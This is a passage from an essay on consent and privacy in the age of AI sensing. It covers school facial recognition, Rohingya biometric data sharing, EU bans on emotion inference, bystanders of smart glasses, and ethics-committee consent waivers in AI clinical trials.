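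This case is hard for the argument from power because premise 1 may be false. Pupils who declined had an ordinary roll call, much as the office staff had equivalent desks. One difference is that the school would use what the camera recorded to judge its pupils, while a film crew doesn't judge anyone. A boy with several unexplained absences might fear that refusing would look suspicious.

Some of the 22 families probably did consent freely, but the decision is still sensible as a rule for schools, since nobody could tell which families those were. Wrongly accepting consent is also worse than wrongly rejecting it, because it gives a child's biometric data to a body the child could not refuse, while a wrong rejection only means that a teacher has to call the register. Even valid consent might not have made the project lawful. The authority also found facial recognition more intrusive than checking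 attendance requires, and under the GDPR consent does not excuse collecting unnecessary data.

### Food, identity cards and a second question

Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled crimes against humanity and acts of genocide in Myanmar, had much more to lose. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government began a joint registration that collected their fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details. The refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other aid. Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. From 2019 these lists drew on the joint registration.

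Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports interviews with 24 Rohingya refugees. All but one said they had believed the registration was only for aid and a headcount. One man noticed on his way home that his receipt had a box about sharing data with Myanmar, and that someone had marked it "yes" without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered being asked about sharing his data said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

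UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. It said that staff had asked refugees separately about sharing data with Myanmar, that those who said no could still get the card, and that the vast majority agreed. It did not say how many refused. During registration, one of its officers had told listeners to a community radio show that the card was not linked to repatriation.

The interviews cannot show what most refugees heard. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 of the 830,000 people for return, or 5%, but 21 of the 24 interviewees were among them. If UNHCR is right that refusals were respected, people who refused would not have been on the lists, so the interviews were likely to miss them. But UNHCR's account does not make the last man's consent valid. If he did not know that he could refuse and keep the card, he was as afraid as he would have been if refusing really meant losing it.

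Nobody had to threaten him, because the same organisation asked for both permissions in one exercise and he reasonably assumed that they went together. UNHCR's own handbook warns staff not to link registration with voluntary return, because refugees may think they must sign up for return to get help. Human Rights Watch recommends collecting the data in two separate exercises, ideally with a strict barrier between the databases. A refugee could then refuse the second request without worrying about food. Since the card required registration, the agency would have to collect less data to help someone who objects to the iris scan itself.

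All 21 refugees whom Myanmar had cleared went into hiding in other camps because they feared forced return. Bangladesh had not forced any of them back by the time of the report, and UNHCR said it had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing. But refugees could not retrieve the data from Myanmar, so a right to withdraw consent could at most have prevented further sharing.

### Can workers refuse?

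A high rate of agreement is poor evidence that workers are free to refuse. If all 200 packers who receive a consent form sign it, they may be content or afraid. What happens to people who refuse is better evidence. If 12 packers refuse and their average week falls from 35 hours to 24 while everyone else's stays the same, they are losing work because they refused. If instead their hours, pay and promotions keep pace with their colleagues' for a year, the employer has some evidence that workers can refuse without being penalized.

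Gig workers have especially good reason to fear refusing consent. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Simet and Bacciarelli write that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them. Workers can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their account. A company that wants a rider's data can therefore make the rider lose income for refusing, even if no manager makes a threat. It could offer fewer deliveries, and the rider might never learn why.

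### Bans that a signature cannot lift

Some laws forbid a practice even if the weaker party agrees to it, so no one has to determine whether the consent was free. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble mentions the imbalance of power in these settings and doubts about whether software can read emotions reliably.

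Other bans in the same Act make an exception for consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes one that has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's free and explicit consent. The exception makes sense there because the ban protects people's control over how others depict them, and someone who permits an image is exercising that control. But a worker who lets his employer read his emotions may be giving in to the pressure that the emotion ban is meant to remove.

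The European Commission's guidelines limit the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm, so the ban does not cover software that judges someone's mood from the wording of an email. It also does not cover a camera that watches a lorry driver for drowsiness, because the guidelines treat tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion. The safety exception is an obvious loophole, because a warehouse could claim to measure packers' stress to prevent accidents. The guidelines reject general stress monitoring, but the ban's strength will depend on whether regulators also reject it.

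The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who find work through apps. Its preamble goes further than the guidelines on consent. Since these workers often cannot refuse without damaging their contract, platforms should not rely on their consent at all. From the start of recruitment, a platform's automated systems may not:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
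- process data on private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively
- infer ethnic origin, migration status, politics, religion, health, disability, union membership or sexual orientation
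- search a biometric database to find out who someone is

A platform may still compare a rider's selfie with an earlier photograph of the same rider. The directive's list is broader than the AI Act's on emotions. It covers any personal data, including the wording of messages, and has no medical or safety exception. The directive also makes it harder to quietly punish a worker for refusing. A human must make any decision to suspend a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks.

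About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, but most EU countries have not yet put these rules into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian news report, writes that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Until a country puts the directive into national law, a rider generally cannot enforce it against a private company, because a directive binds governments.

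The ban on inferring emotions needs no national law of this kind and has applied since February 2025. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the Act's bans would begin in August 2026. The following month, Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. The Act also has rules for uses it permits but considers "high-risk", including AI that monitors and evaluates workers, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027.

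California may follow with its own ban on AI emotion-reading tools at work and on the collection of neural data (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*).

### How losing a choice can help

Taking away people's power to agree can protect them, as the secret ballot shows. Voters may not show anyone a marked ballot in the polling station, even if they want to. Because voters can't prove how they voted, a boss gains little by demanding a particular vote. If voters could waive secrecy, the boss could ask all his employees to do so and draw conclusions about anyone who declined.

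Job applicants can be better off when they can't waive a ban on emotion-reading cameras at work. Suppose that 20 people apply for 10 places in a warehouse whose managers want to use such a camera. Each applicant would prefer a job without the camera, but would rather have the job with it than no job. If applicants can waive the ban, those who do get ahead of those who don't, so all 20 waive it. Each then has the same one-in-two chance of a job as before, but the job comes with a camera. If nobody can waive the ban, each has the same chance of a job without one.

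Each of these applicants chooses sensibly given what the others are doing, yet all of them end up worse off. None has made the kind of mistake that worries Segal and Wendler, and better information would not help them. A right to opt in would not help either, because the people who did not opt in would stand out.

The example assumes that the warehouse hires 10 people with or without the camera. If the camera made the warehouse much more productive, it might hire 12, or pay more, and the ban would deprive workers of those jobs or higher wages. Such a gain is unlikely if the software is bad at detecting emotions. It is more likely with a system that keeps tired drivers from crashing, which is a good reason for the law to treat fatigue differently.

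### What people lose

The main objection to these bans is that they remove options some people want. A call-centre worker who does not notice when she is getting angry might welcome software that detects anger in her voice and suggests a break. Under the AI Act, her employer generally may not give her such a tool, even if she is a competent adult who sincerely asks for it. The law protects her from pressure by taking away her power to consent to something she wants, the trade-off Wertheimer described.

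The ban restricts her employer, not her. The Act does not restrict purely personal use of AI, so she could practise with a similar program at home without her employer ever seeing the results. This would give her some of what she wanted, though she would have to pay for it herself and it would not help during a difficult call.

Lawmakers also can't easily let a willing employee consent without exposing her colleagues to pressure. If her employer could accept her permission, it could ask everyone else for theirs. Someone would then have to work out which of those who agreed meant it, and the Swedish authority could not have done that even for 22 pupils. This argument is convincing when many people would face pressure, few really want the practice, and the harm is serious. Emotion inference at work probably meets all three conditions.

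The reply is weaker in the translator's case. If the law forbade her to license her voice, the agency might withdraw the job, and a rule meant to protect her would leave her poorer. A minimum price, or a limit on how the agency may use the recordings, would let her keep the income. A union might also negotiate terms that she could not get alone.

These laws help the packer only a little. The directive would not cover him even in Italy, because he works directly for the warehouse and not through an app. The GDPR prevents his employer from relying on his signature, and the AI Act prevents it from reading his mood, but neither completely bans timing his movements and scoring them. For a research study, his employer could keep managers from learning who had refused to take part, as in a secret ballot. It could not hide a refusal of the daily score, because the score is meant to tell his manager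 how fast he works.

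## Bystanders and ambient sensing

A bystander is a person whose data is captured by a device that someone else owns or uses. The packer at least knows that a monitor is timing him and who installed it, but a bystander often knows neither. Ambient sensing, the continuous capture of sound, images or movement in a space, inevitably creates bystanders because it covers everyone present.

Cameras and microphones pick up anyone within range, including people who have not agreed to it. AI glasses have a camera in the frame that captures whatever the wearer faces, and software can describe the image through a small speaker. A smart speaker records whoever is talking after it detects a wake word, while an AI note-taker transcribes a whole conversation and drafts a summary. A hospital may install a ceiling sensor that tracks the outlines of bodies and alerts a nurse when someone falls. The European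 Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) warns that some glasses can pick up background conversations that the wearer is not part of.

### Why each condition fails

Most bystanders lack the information needed to consent. Someone filming with a phone has to hold it up, which people recognise as filming. In CIVICUS LENS's *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026), Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch points out that people who see a camera can walk away, behave differently or ask its owner to stop. Someone wearing camera glasses can start filming with a spoken command or a touch, which bystanders may not notice.

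Even a woman who notices the camera can't foresee what others will learn from the footage. She knows people can see her leaving a clinic, but not that software might connect her face with the clinic and the time of day. She also can't tell who will watch the footage. Digitalis describes a report in the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet about Kenyan subcontractors who labelled footage from smart glasses for Meta, the company behind the best-selling model. They said they had seen bathroom visits, bank cards and naked bodies, which the wearers themselves had probably not expected them to see.

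A bystander's choice is not very free, because she can refuse only by leaving. A pedestrian can cross the road, but a train passenger has to wait for the next station and a patient in a waiting room would miss her appointment. Staying can also harm her. The EDPB notes that people may alter their behaviour and "suppress spontaneity" merely because someone could be filming them, so a woman who stops dancing in the park has lost something even if the camera was off.

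Bystanders give no recognisable sign of agreement. People have to use streets, so walking down one cannot count as consent. In *The connected gaze*, an interview study commissioned by the EDPB, Bruna (2026) discusses "implicit consent" to filming and links it to the place and the intent of the person filming. Such a convention may well cover holiday photos at a famous viewpoint, but it doesn't extend to software that identifies people in the background. Some bystanders are also small children, who could not validly consent even if asked.

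### Two hundred passers-by

Suppose the man with AI glasses passes 200 people on a shopping street. Each would agree to be in his footage with probability 0.95, and their answers are independent. The probability that all of them agree is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004

or about one walk in 28,000. On average ten people would refuse. If he spent 30 seconds asking each person, he would need 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes, for a walk that takes five.

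Even in a crowd of 14, it is more likely than not that at least one person objects. For an even chance that all 200 people agree, each would have to agree with a probability of about 0.9965.

A figure of 0.95 is also generous. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, commissioned a survey of 1,164 people in Germany, and 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses. Even if the remaining 24% would all say yes, the chance that five strangers would all agree is 0.24^5, or about 0.0008. More people might accept glasses that describe the street and store nothing.

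The weakest assumption is that people answer independently, since friends tend to give the same answer and a crowd at a street festival may be happier about cameras than commuters are. If all 200 people always answered alike, the chance that everyone would consent would rise to 95%. Real crowds fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement, but the wearer would still need the 100 minutes to find out whether everyone consents.

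Consent waives only the claim of the person who gives it, so if someone is filming 200 people, 190 of them can permit him to film them whatever the other ten think. He needs everyone's agreement only because his camera can't leave the ten out. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) describes a prototype called SITARA that blurs people at the moment of capture and decrypts the original image only with their consent. Somebody would still have to ask for consent, but anyone who refused or was never asked would stay blurred.

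### When one person's agreement exposes others

Suppose the man records a conversation over coffee with a friend who agrees to it. The microphone also picks up the couple at the next table, and the friend talks about her sister's divorce. The friend cannot consent for the couple or her sister, just as the owner of a smart speaker cannot consent for her guests.

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of AI assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. Some of those people never use the assistant, but it may sense them in a shared room, or the user may give it information about them. The assistant may reveal stored data to someone else who uses it, allow sensitive inferences about people who don't, or mistake a third person's speech for the user's. For example, if a dinner guest says near a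 smart speaker that he is thinking of leaving his wife, the assistant might record that the host is considering divorce.

A person can also lose privacy without appearing in a recording. In 2014 Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority". If a few people disclose both a visible trait and a private fact, an analyst can learn how the two are correlated and then infer the private fact about everyone who shows the trait.

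For example, 500 volunteers might let researchers film them walking and compare the videos with their medical records. All give valid consent, and the researchers train a model to detect the early stages of a nerve disease from the way people walk. Someone then runs the model on footage from AI glasses. Of 1,000 pedestrians, ten have the disease, and the model flags eight of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, which is about 50. Whoever ran the model now has private medical information about eight pedestrians, some of whom may not know they are ill, and false information about roughly 50 others. None of them could have prevented this by refusing to join the study.

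Better consent forms for the volunteers would not help the pedestrians. The volunteers did nothing wrong, and it would be strange to let every pedestrian veto medical research she takes no part in. Not every inference wrongs the person it concerns. A neurologist who notices a stranger's limp is in much the same position as Eyal's doctor, who sees a mole from across the desk. But an insurer that screens a whole street and raises premiums is exploiting what people cannot hide. The limit has to apply to whoever uses the model on people, because the consent of those who supplied the data does not protect anyone else.

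### Can a light replace consent?

People wearing smart glasses who can't ask passers-by for consent can perhaps at least tell them they are being recorded. Meta's glasses have a small white light that blinks when they take a photo or video. The light can alert people only if they see it and know what it means.

*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a study by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of digital violence, in which 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on smart glasses as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has an interest in this result because it wants to ban the sale of these glasses in Germany, but an American consumer survey had similar findings. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) reports that 71% of adults were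 at least somewhat familiar with camera glasses, but only 20% were very confident that they could recognise them.

Hamburg's data protection authority examined Meta's smart glasses and judged their recording light "not easily recognisable" (Nicolaus, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*). *Wer erkannt wird* (2026), a German blog post about the findings, explains that the light is even harder to see in sunlight. When recording video, the glasses check for a covered light only at the start, so a wearer can tape over it a moment later. The Irish Times (2026) reports that Meta issued an update in July to prevent tampering, but critics consider it insufficient. Digitalis mentions sellers on Facebook Marketplace who offered to remove the light for $100.

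Meta could fix much of this with a brighter light and better sensors. A harder problem is that the light comes on only for recording. Kimery (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters*, points out that the AI can use the camera to analyse the surroundings without turning the light on. Yet this analysis is the part bystanders are least able to foresee.

Even a perfect recording light would only tell people they are being filmed, without giving them a way to refuse. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people must first learn about the filming and then physically approach the wearer to ask for deletion. This is hard for a woman who has just noticed a strange man filming her. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 and found a shift towards discreet filming from the wearer's point of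 view, which bystanders can hardly detect. One of the researchers, Egliston, told 404 Media that relying on a light "leaves the burden on the people being filmed". Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports in *Smart glasses and online safety* that some people have demanded money from victims before they would remove a video.

Bystanders could instead refuse in advance, as Georgette Malette did with her card. Engineers have tried badges and gestures that signal a camera to stop, phones that broadcast their owner's wishes, and infrared lights that blind the camera. But a camera has to capture an image of a badge to read it, and a manufacturer can build glasses that don't respond to it. A visible badge also draws attention to someone who wanted none. Badges also don't yet have the legal force of Malette's card, which her doctor had a duty to obey once he knew of it.

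### How far wearers will go

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the information and protection that bystanders expect with what wearers of smart glasses are willing to provide. The survey covered 525 people in China, of whom 232 were current or potential wearers and 293 were people the glasses might capture. Both groups gave ratings for six situations, which combined three kinds of place (public, semi-public, and private or sensitive) with two kinds of company (strangers and acquaintances).

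Bystanders consistently wanted more control over data sharing than wearers would give, and a stronger guarantee that the wearer would ask first. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large). The disagreements were sharper in sensitive places, where between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would take defensive action. These are stated intentions, and people who say they would confront a stranger may well keep quiet when it happens. The disagreement is harder to dismiss, because wearers had every reason to sound considerate in a survey and still offered less than bystanders wanted.

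In a second study, Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 people in pairs, drawing on researchers' theoretical expertise and on the practical experience of users. They rated 12 technologies for protecting bystanders and ran into four trade-offs:

- A signal that everyone notices also disrupts the conversation.
- Tools that let bystanders refuse make them responsible for defending themselves.
- Automatic protection takes control away from the wearer.
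- Holding people to account requires them to prove who they are, which costs them privacy.

The last trade-off affects bystanders who want to be left out of footage. If they register their faces so that cameras will blur them, every camera has to check faces against the register, and they have given their biometric data to a system they wanted to avoid.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from incompatible requirements rather than a lack of goodwill. They propose different protections for different places: simple visible signals in public, negotiation in semi-public places and automatic protection in sensitive ones. Automatic protection makes sense in changing rooms, where few wearers have a good reason to film. The proposal offers less to pedestrians, who would get an improved version of the recording light.

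### Who has to tell the passer-by

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its statement on 13 October 2026. European data protection law places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. With smart glasses, the controller may be the wearer, the manufacturer, the provider of a connected app or AI service, or several of them together.

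The household exemption, which covers purely personal activities, often frees the wearer from these duties. A wearer who shares a video with one friend, or uses the glasses as a translator in a private setting, falls outside the GDPR. The Board reads the exemption narrowly. A wearer who posts the video on a public account, or who films for work or a political campaign, becomes a controller and has to inform the people they film. Exempt wearers are still subject to other laws, including criminal law.

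The exemption is less clear for a man who films a street and shows the footage to nobody. In *Ryneš* (2014), one of the judgments the Board cites for its narrow reading, the EU's Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not apply to a home security camera that also covered the public street. Someone who walks around with a camera on his face films far more of the street than a camera fixed to a house. The statement calls for a case-by-case assessment, which is of little use to a pedestrian as she walks past.

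The company's legal position is clearer than the wearer's. If a wearer asks what is in front of them and a provider analyses the camera image to answer, the provider is a controller for the data of everyone in the picture, even when the wearer is exempt. It "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet its own obligations, such as informing those people. The rule is sensible because, if a company could leave this job to wearers and most wearers had no legal duty to do it, often nobody would have to inform the passer-by. The wearer also has no list of what the company does with the image and no power to change those uses.

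The statement is not binding, and it doesn't explain how a company can inform someone whose name and address it doesn't know. A company that took the duty seriously might have to collect less data about bystanders, because it could otherwise end up identifying strangers to tell them it had filmed them.

### NameTag

Bystanders would lose the most if smart glasses could identify them. On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had built parts of a face-recognition feature, known internally as NameTag, into its glasses' companion app. Once activated, it would recognise people in view of the camera and alert the wearer. Meta had added the code over several updates that year, while saying publicly that it was still "thinking through" face recognition.

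Meta had not switched the feature on, but three AI models were already on customers' phones. One found faces, one cropped them and one turned them into biometric data, according to passages of the report quoted by the blog Pixel Envy. Outside experts reproduced the analysis. WIRED found that a day later, Meta released a version without these components. More than 50 million phones had the app. A Meta vice president called the feature "purely exploratory" and said the company had made no final decision about it.

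The Next Web also reports that the app had a folder for cropped pictures and biometric signatures of faces it did not recognise. Even a version of NameTag that named only friends who had opted in would have to measure a passer-by's face and compare it with theirs to find out whether she was one of them. The friends' consent can't cover that measurement, and the app would take it before anyone could ask the passer-by for hers.

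In April, more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta scrap NameTag because stalkers and abusers could use it to identify strangers, according to EPIC's *WIRED* (2026). A woman hiding from a violent former husband has the most to fear from it. She might accept strangers seeing her face as long as they don't learn her name.

### The case for the glasses

Karina Henseleit, a German disability adviser who has been blind since birth, uses smart glasses to describe her reflection in the mirror, including stains on her clothes. In *Wer erkannt wird*, she says she is now unsure when to put them on. In Greater Manchester, the optometrist Aled Brassington sells Meta's glasses, mostly to people who see poorly or have learning difficulties. One customer who can barely read now uses them to have letters and medicine labels read aloud. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) reports that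 after a week of British press coverage of "pervert glasses", Brassington's patients worried that strangers would think the worst of them.

Blind people's need is a strong argument for allowing cameras that describe things, but a much weaker one for letting every wearer store and publish what the camera sees. Henseleit's mirror and the medicine labels involve no bystander, and a blind man in the street needs to hear that a cyclist is coming but doesn't need to keep a film of her. Face recognition is a harder case because some blind people might reasonably want to know which friend has just entered the room. According to *Wer erkannt wird*, Meta wanted to offer it to blind people first and then to everybody. Blind people's need may justify offering the feature to them, but it doesn't justify offering it to everybody.

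Camera glasses may also make their wearers safer. Bruna found that people use them to gather evidence for everyday disputes, and a woman harassed on her way home might be glad of a recording. But a harasser can use the glasses too. Defenders correctly point out that people already film secretly with phones and action cameras, though filming a stranger's face with a phone usually requires pointing it at her.

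The further defence that existing law is enough is weak, because laws against covert filming mostly depend on a complaint and help little when victims never learn they were filmed. HateAid's co-founder Anna-Lena von Hodenberg identifies the first hurdle as "Do you know that you are filmed?" Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has expressed confidence in the EU's current rules, while insisting that benefits for disabled people do not exempt the devices from them. Much covert filming is already illegal, and *Umstrittene Geräte* (Bergt, 2026) reports that the Hamburg authority sees hardly any lawful use for the recording function.

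German authorities disagree about whether the glasses are legal to sell. Nicolaus reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (2026) that the Federal Network Agency saw no ground for a ban in August because it considered the light recognisable. Hamburg took the opposite view. That same month, HateAid announced in *Big Brother is watching* that it had filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, and prosecutors began a preliminary review. Soares writes that Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law.

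Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, require changes to glasses already sold, and bar the training of AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The court is expected to rule by 24 December. The Dutch data protection authority has examined six models and advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use for now. It also urges venue owners to ban them in advance through house rules, which pedestrians cannot do.

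### A hospital room

A hospital controls its rooms even more closely than a café owner controls a café. It knows where its sensors are, can put a sign on the door, and knows most of the people who come in. Perhaps 30 people enter a patient's room over a four-day stay. If asking each one for consent takes 30 seconds, asking them all takes 15 minutes, so lack of time doesn't justify failing to ask. If each person agrees with probability 0.95, all 30 agree about 21% of the time. That is far more often than on the street, but somebody still usually objects.

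How much their answers are worth depends on what they would lose by refusing:

| Person | When the hospital could ask | Cost of refusing a fall sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | At admission, if she is able to decide | Small, if staff check on her in person instead |
| Patient in the next bed | At admission | A move to another room, if one is free |
| Visitor | At the door | The visit, unless staff can switch the sensor off |
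| Nurse | Before the hospital installs it | Possibly her standing with her employer |

The patient can give valid consent if the hospital offers her equally good care without the sensor. She also benefits from the sensor, since it may bring help when she falls. Her daughter benefits less and has more reason to feel trapped, because if she objects and staff cannot pause the sensor, she has to choose between keeping her privacy and visiting her mother.

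An AI note-taker raises a different problem because it can record people other than the patient. A doctor can ask the patient before switching it on, and if she says no, he can write the notes himself. But when he asks about illness in the family, her daughter, who is also in the room, may answer that she carries a gene for breast cancer. Doctors have always written such things down, usually in a few words, but the note-taker may capture everything the daughter says, along with her voice, and a software company may process it. The doctor should ask everyone in the room, and ask again when somebody new comes in. On a busy ward, where nurses and cleaners pass through during a conversation, he will often forget.

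A pause button would solve much of the daughter's problem, because she could use it without giving up the visit. It would help the nurse less. A fall sensor also records how often she comes in and how long she stays, and the hospital could use that to judge her work. If the system logs every pause, her manager can see who uses the button often.

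## Ethics review in place of individual consent

A hospital that cannot get consent from everyone who passes its sensors can submit the project to ethics review, in which a committee independent of the people running the project examines it and decides whether it may go ahead. An American review board that approves trials of drugs or medical devices must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution.

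### What a committee can give

An ethics committee protects people from harm better than most of them could protect themselves. Its members can read a long protocol, ask for the results of earlier tests, and notice that an AI tool has never worked outside the hospital that built it. They can demand changes, refuse approval, or end a study that is causing unexpected serious harm. A committee's refusal also protects more people than a single patient's does, including those who would have signed a consent form without reading it.

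An ethics board cannot give the patient's own permission. Unlike a proxy, who speaks for one particular person, the board usually doesn't know who the patient is. As O'Rourke and colleagues point out, boards judge a study before it starts and for the target population in general, so a study that suits most people may still trouble some participants.

When the FDA proposed letting boards waive consent for low-risk trials, one critic wrote that no third party should decide for the subjects what counts as minimal risk. The agency replied in the final rule, *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), that boards have made such judgements for decades. That answers a doubt about the boards' skill, but the critic was also asking what right they have to decide. A board may be better than the subjects at estimating a risk and still have no right to accept it on their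 behalf.

A board's approval is easiest to defend when the study takes little or nothing from its subjects that they have a right to withhold. The American rules for waiving consent are meant to identify such studies.

### The five American criteria

A board may waive consent only if it finds and documents all of the following:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
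3. If it uses identifiable information or samples, they could not practicably do without the identities.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers will give the subjects further information afterwards.

Most of these criteria have applied to federally funded research since 1991, and the FDA's rule extended them to trials of drugs and devices. Whether a study meets the criteria depends almost entirely on what "minimal risk" and "practicably" mean.

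Research poses minimal risk when the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely or serious than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The definition does not specify whose daily life. A motorcycle courier faces a real risk of injury every day, so on one reading researchers could expose him to an equal risk without his consent. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* rules this out by using the average person in the general population as the standard. That is the better reading, but the FDA declined to add it to the definition when commenters raised the problem.

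Risk is harder to judge in a trial that compares two ways of caring for very ill people. Suppose that 4% of patients die under the usual care and nobody knows whether a new tool would raise or lower that figure by one percentage point. If a board counts only the risk it expects the study to add, it will find none and class the trial as minimal risk, even though lives are at stake. If it counts the harm that would follow if the tool proved worse, the risk is one extra death in every 100 patients, far more than the risks of daily life. O'Rourke and colleagues note that bioethicists still disagree about whether choosing a patient's treatment at random adds risk.

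"Practicably" is even looser. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, tried to tighten it in 2008. *Recommendations Regarding the Provisions for Waiver or Alteration of the Informed Consent* requires that the research be impracticable without a waiver, not merely that consent be impracticable to get. A board cannot accept convenience as a sufficient reason, but it can accept that a sample of willing people would be badly biased, that many of the subjects have moved or died, or that tracing people would invade their privacy, for instance by attaching names to anonymous samples.

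The FDA reads "impracticable" in much the same way, and adds that a delay, such as waiting years for new samples of a rare disease, can count as impracticable if it is long enough to raise ethical or scientific concerns. According to one comment the FDA received, some review boards take the word to mean impossible, while others are satisfied if the investigator is reluctant to ask for consent. The FDA answered that reluctance is not a valid reason.

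The main weakness of the practicability criterion is that boards apply it to the study as designed, and researchers choose the design. A study of every patient in a hospital cannot be done with willing patients alone, though a study of willing patients might answer nearly the same question. The FDA also refused to require consent from subjects whom researchers could easily ask. The emergency exception requires researchers to try to obtain consent, but under a minimal-risk waiver they may enroll a patient who is awake without asking, even if asking would take only a minute.

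The fourth criterion could correct for this, because SACHRP tells boards to consider whether the subjects would generally feel that the waiver violated their rights. For example, the placenta has a special meaning in some cultures, and people might object strongly to research on it without consent. But the FDA rejected a proposal to make researchers show that most of the target population would take part, calling it unduly burdensome. It would be a burden for a study of old records, but a large trial could easily ask a few hundred people in the same position as its subjects. Without asking, the board is assuming that people would consent, and nobody has checked.

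### Copenhagen: the dispatchers signed

When someone's heart stops at home, survival depends partly on how quickly the person who answers the emergency call recognises it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI could help. From September 2018 to December 2019, a model analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency service live, estimating the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. It processed 169,049 of the 226,130 calls the service received in that time and missed the rest because its servers were sometimes down.

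When the probability passed a set threshold, chance decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The researchers then compared the calls that turned out to concern real cardiac arrests:

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |

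The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Yet across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected only 77.5%. Dispatchers apparently ignored many alerts, perhaps because fewer than one in five was correct. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent about 1,500 more ambulances on full emergency calls.

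The dispatchers gave written consent, which makes sense because the trial measured their work. But the software also analysed the callers' words, and the patients had the most to gain or lose. Researchers could not have asked either group for consent. A woman kneeling beside her collapsed husband cannot consider a consent form, and reading it to her would use up the seconds the alert was meant to save.

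Independent review matters most when people can't be asked for consent, because nothing else can take the place of that consent. Yet the regional research ethics committee waived its approval requirement. Outsiders knew about the study, since the Danish Patient Safety Authority approved it and the researchers registered it with the data protection agency. But an ethics committee was the obvious body to consider whether the trial was fair to the callers and patients.

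An ethics committee would have had to think hard about the suppressed alerts. In 336 calls, the software correctly flagged a cardiac arrest and the trial kept the warning from the dispatcher, though the results suggest that the patients lost little. Those dispatchers worked as they always had, and nobody knew beforehand whether the warnings would help. A committee could have accepted the design on these grounds while insisting on a rule for ending the trial early if the alerts were clearly saving lives.

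### South Korea: 72,695 patients and three reasons

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol of VITAL-MD, a trial in four South Korean hospitals. Each hospital began with its usual early warning scores, which staff use to spot patients who are getting worse. The hospitals then switched, one at a time and in random order, to DeepCARS, a program made by VUNO that uses pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. A high score alerts a response team, which does not have to act on it.

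The trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included every adult on the general wards with recorded vital signs, an expected 72,695 people. The first results are due in 2027. Each hospital's review board waived consent, and the protocol gives three reasons.

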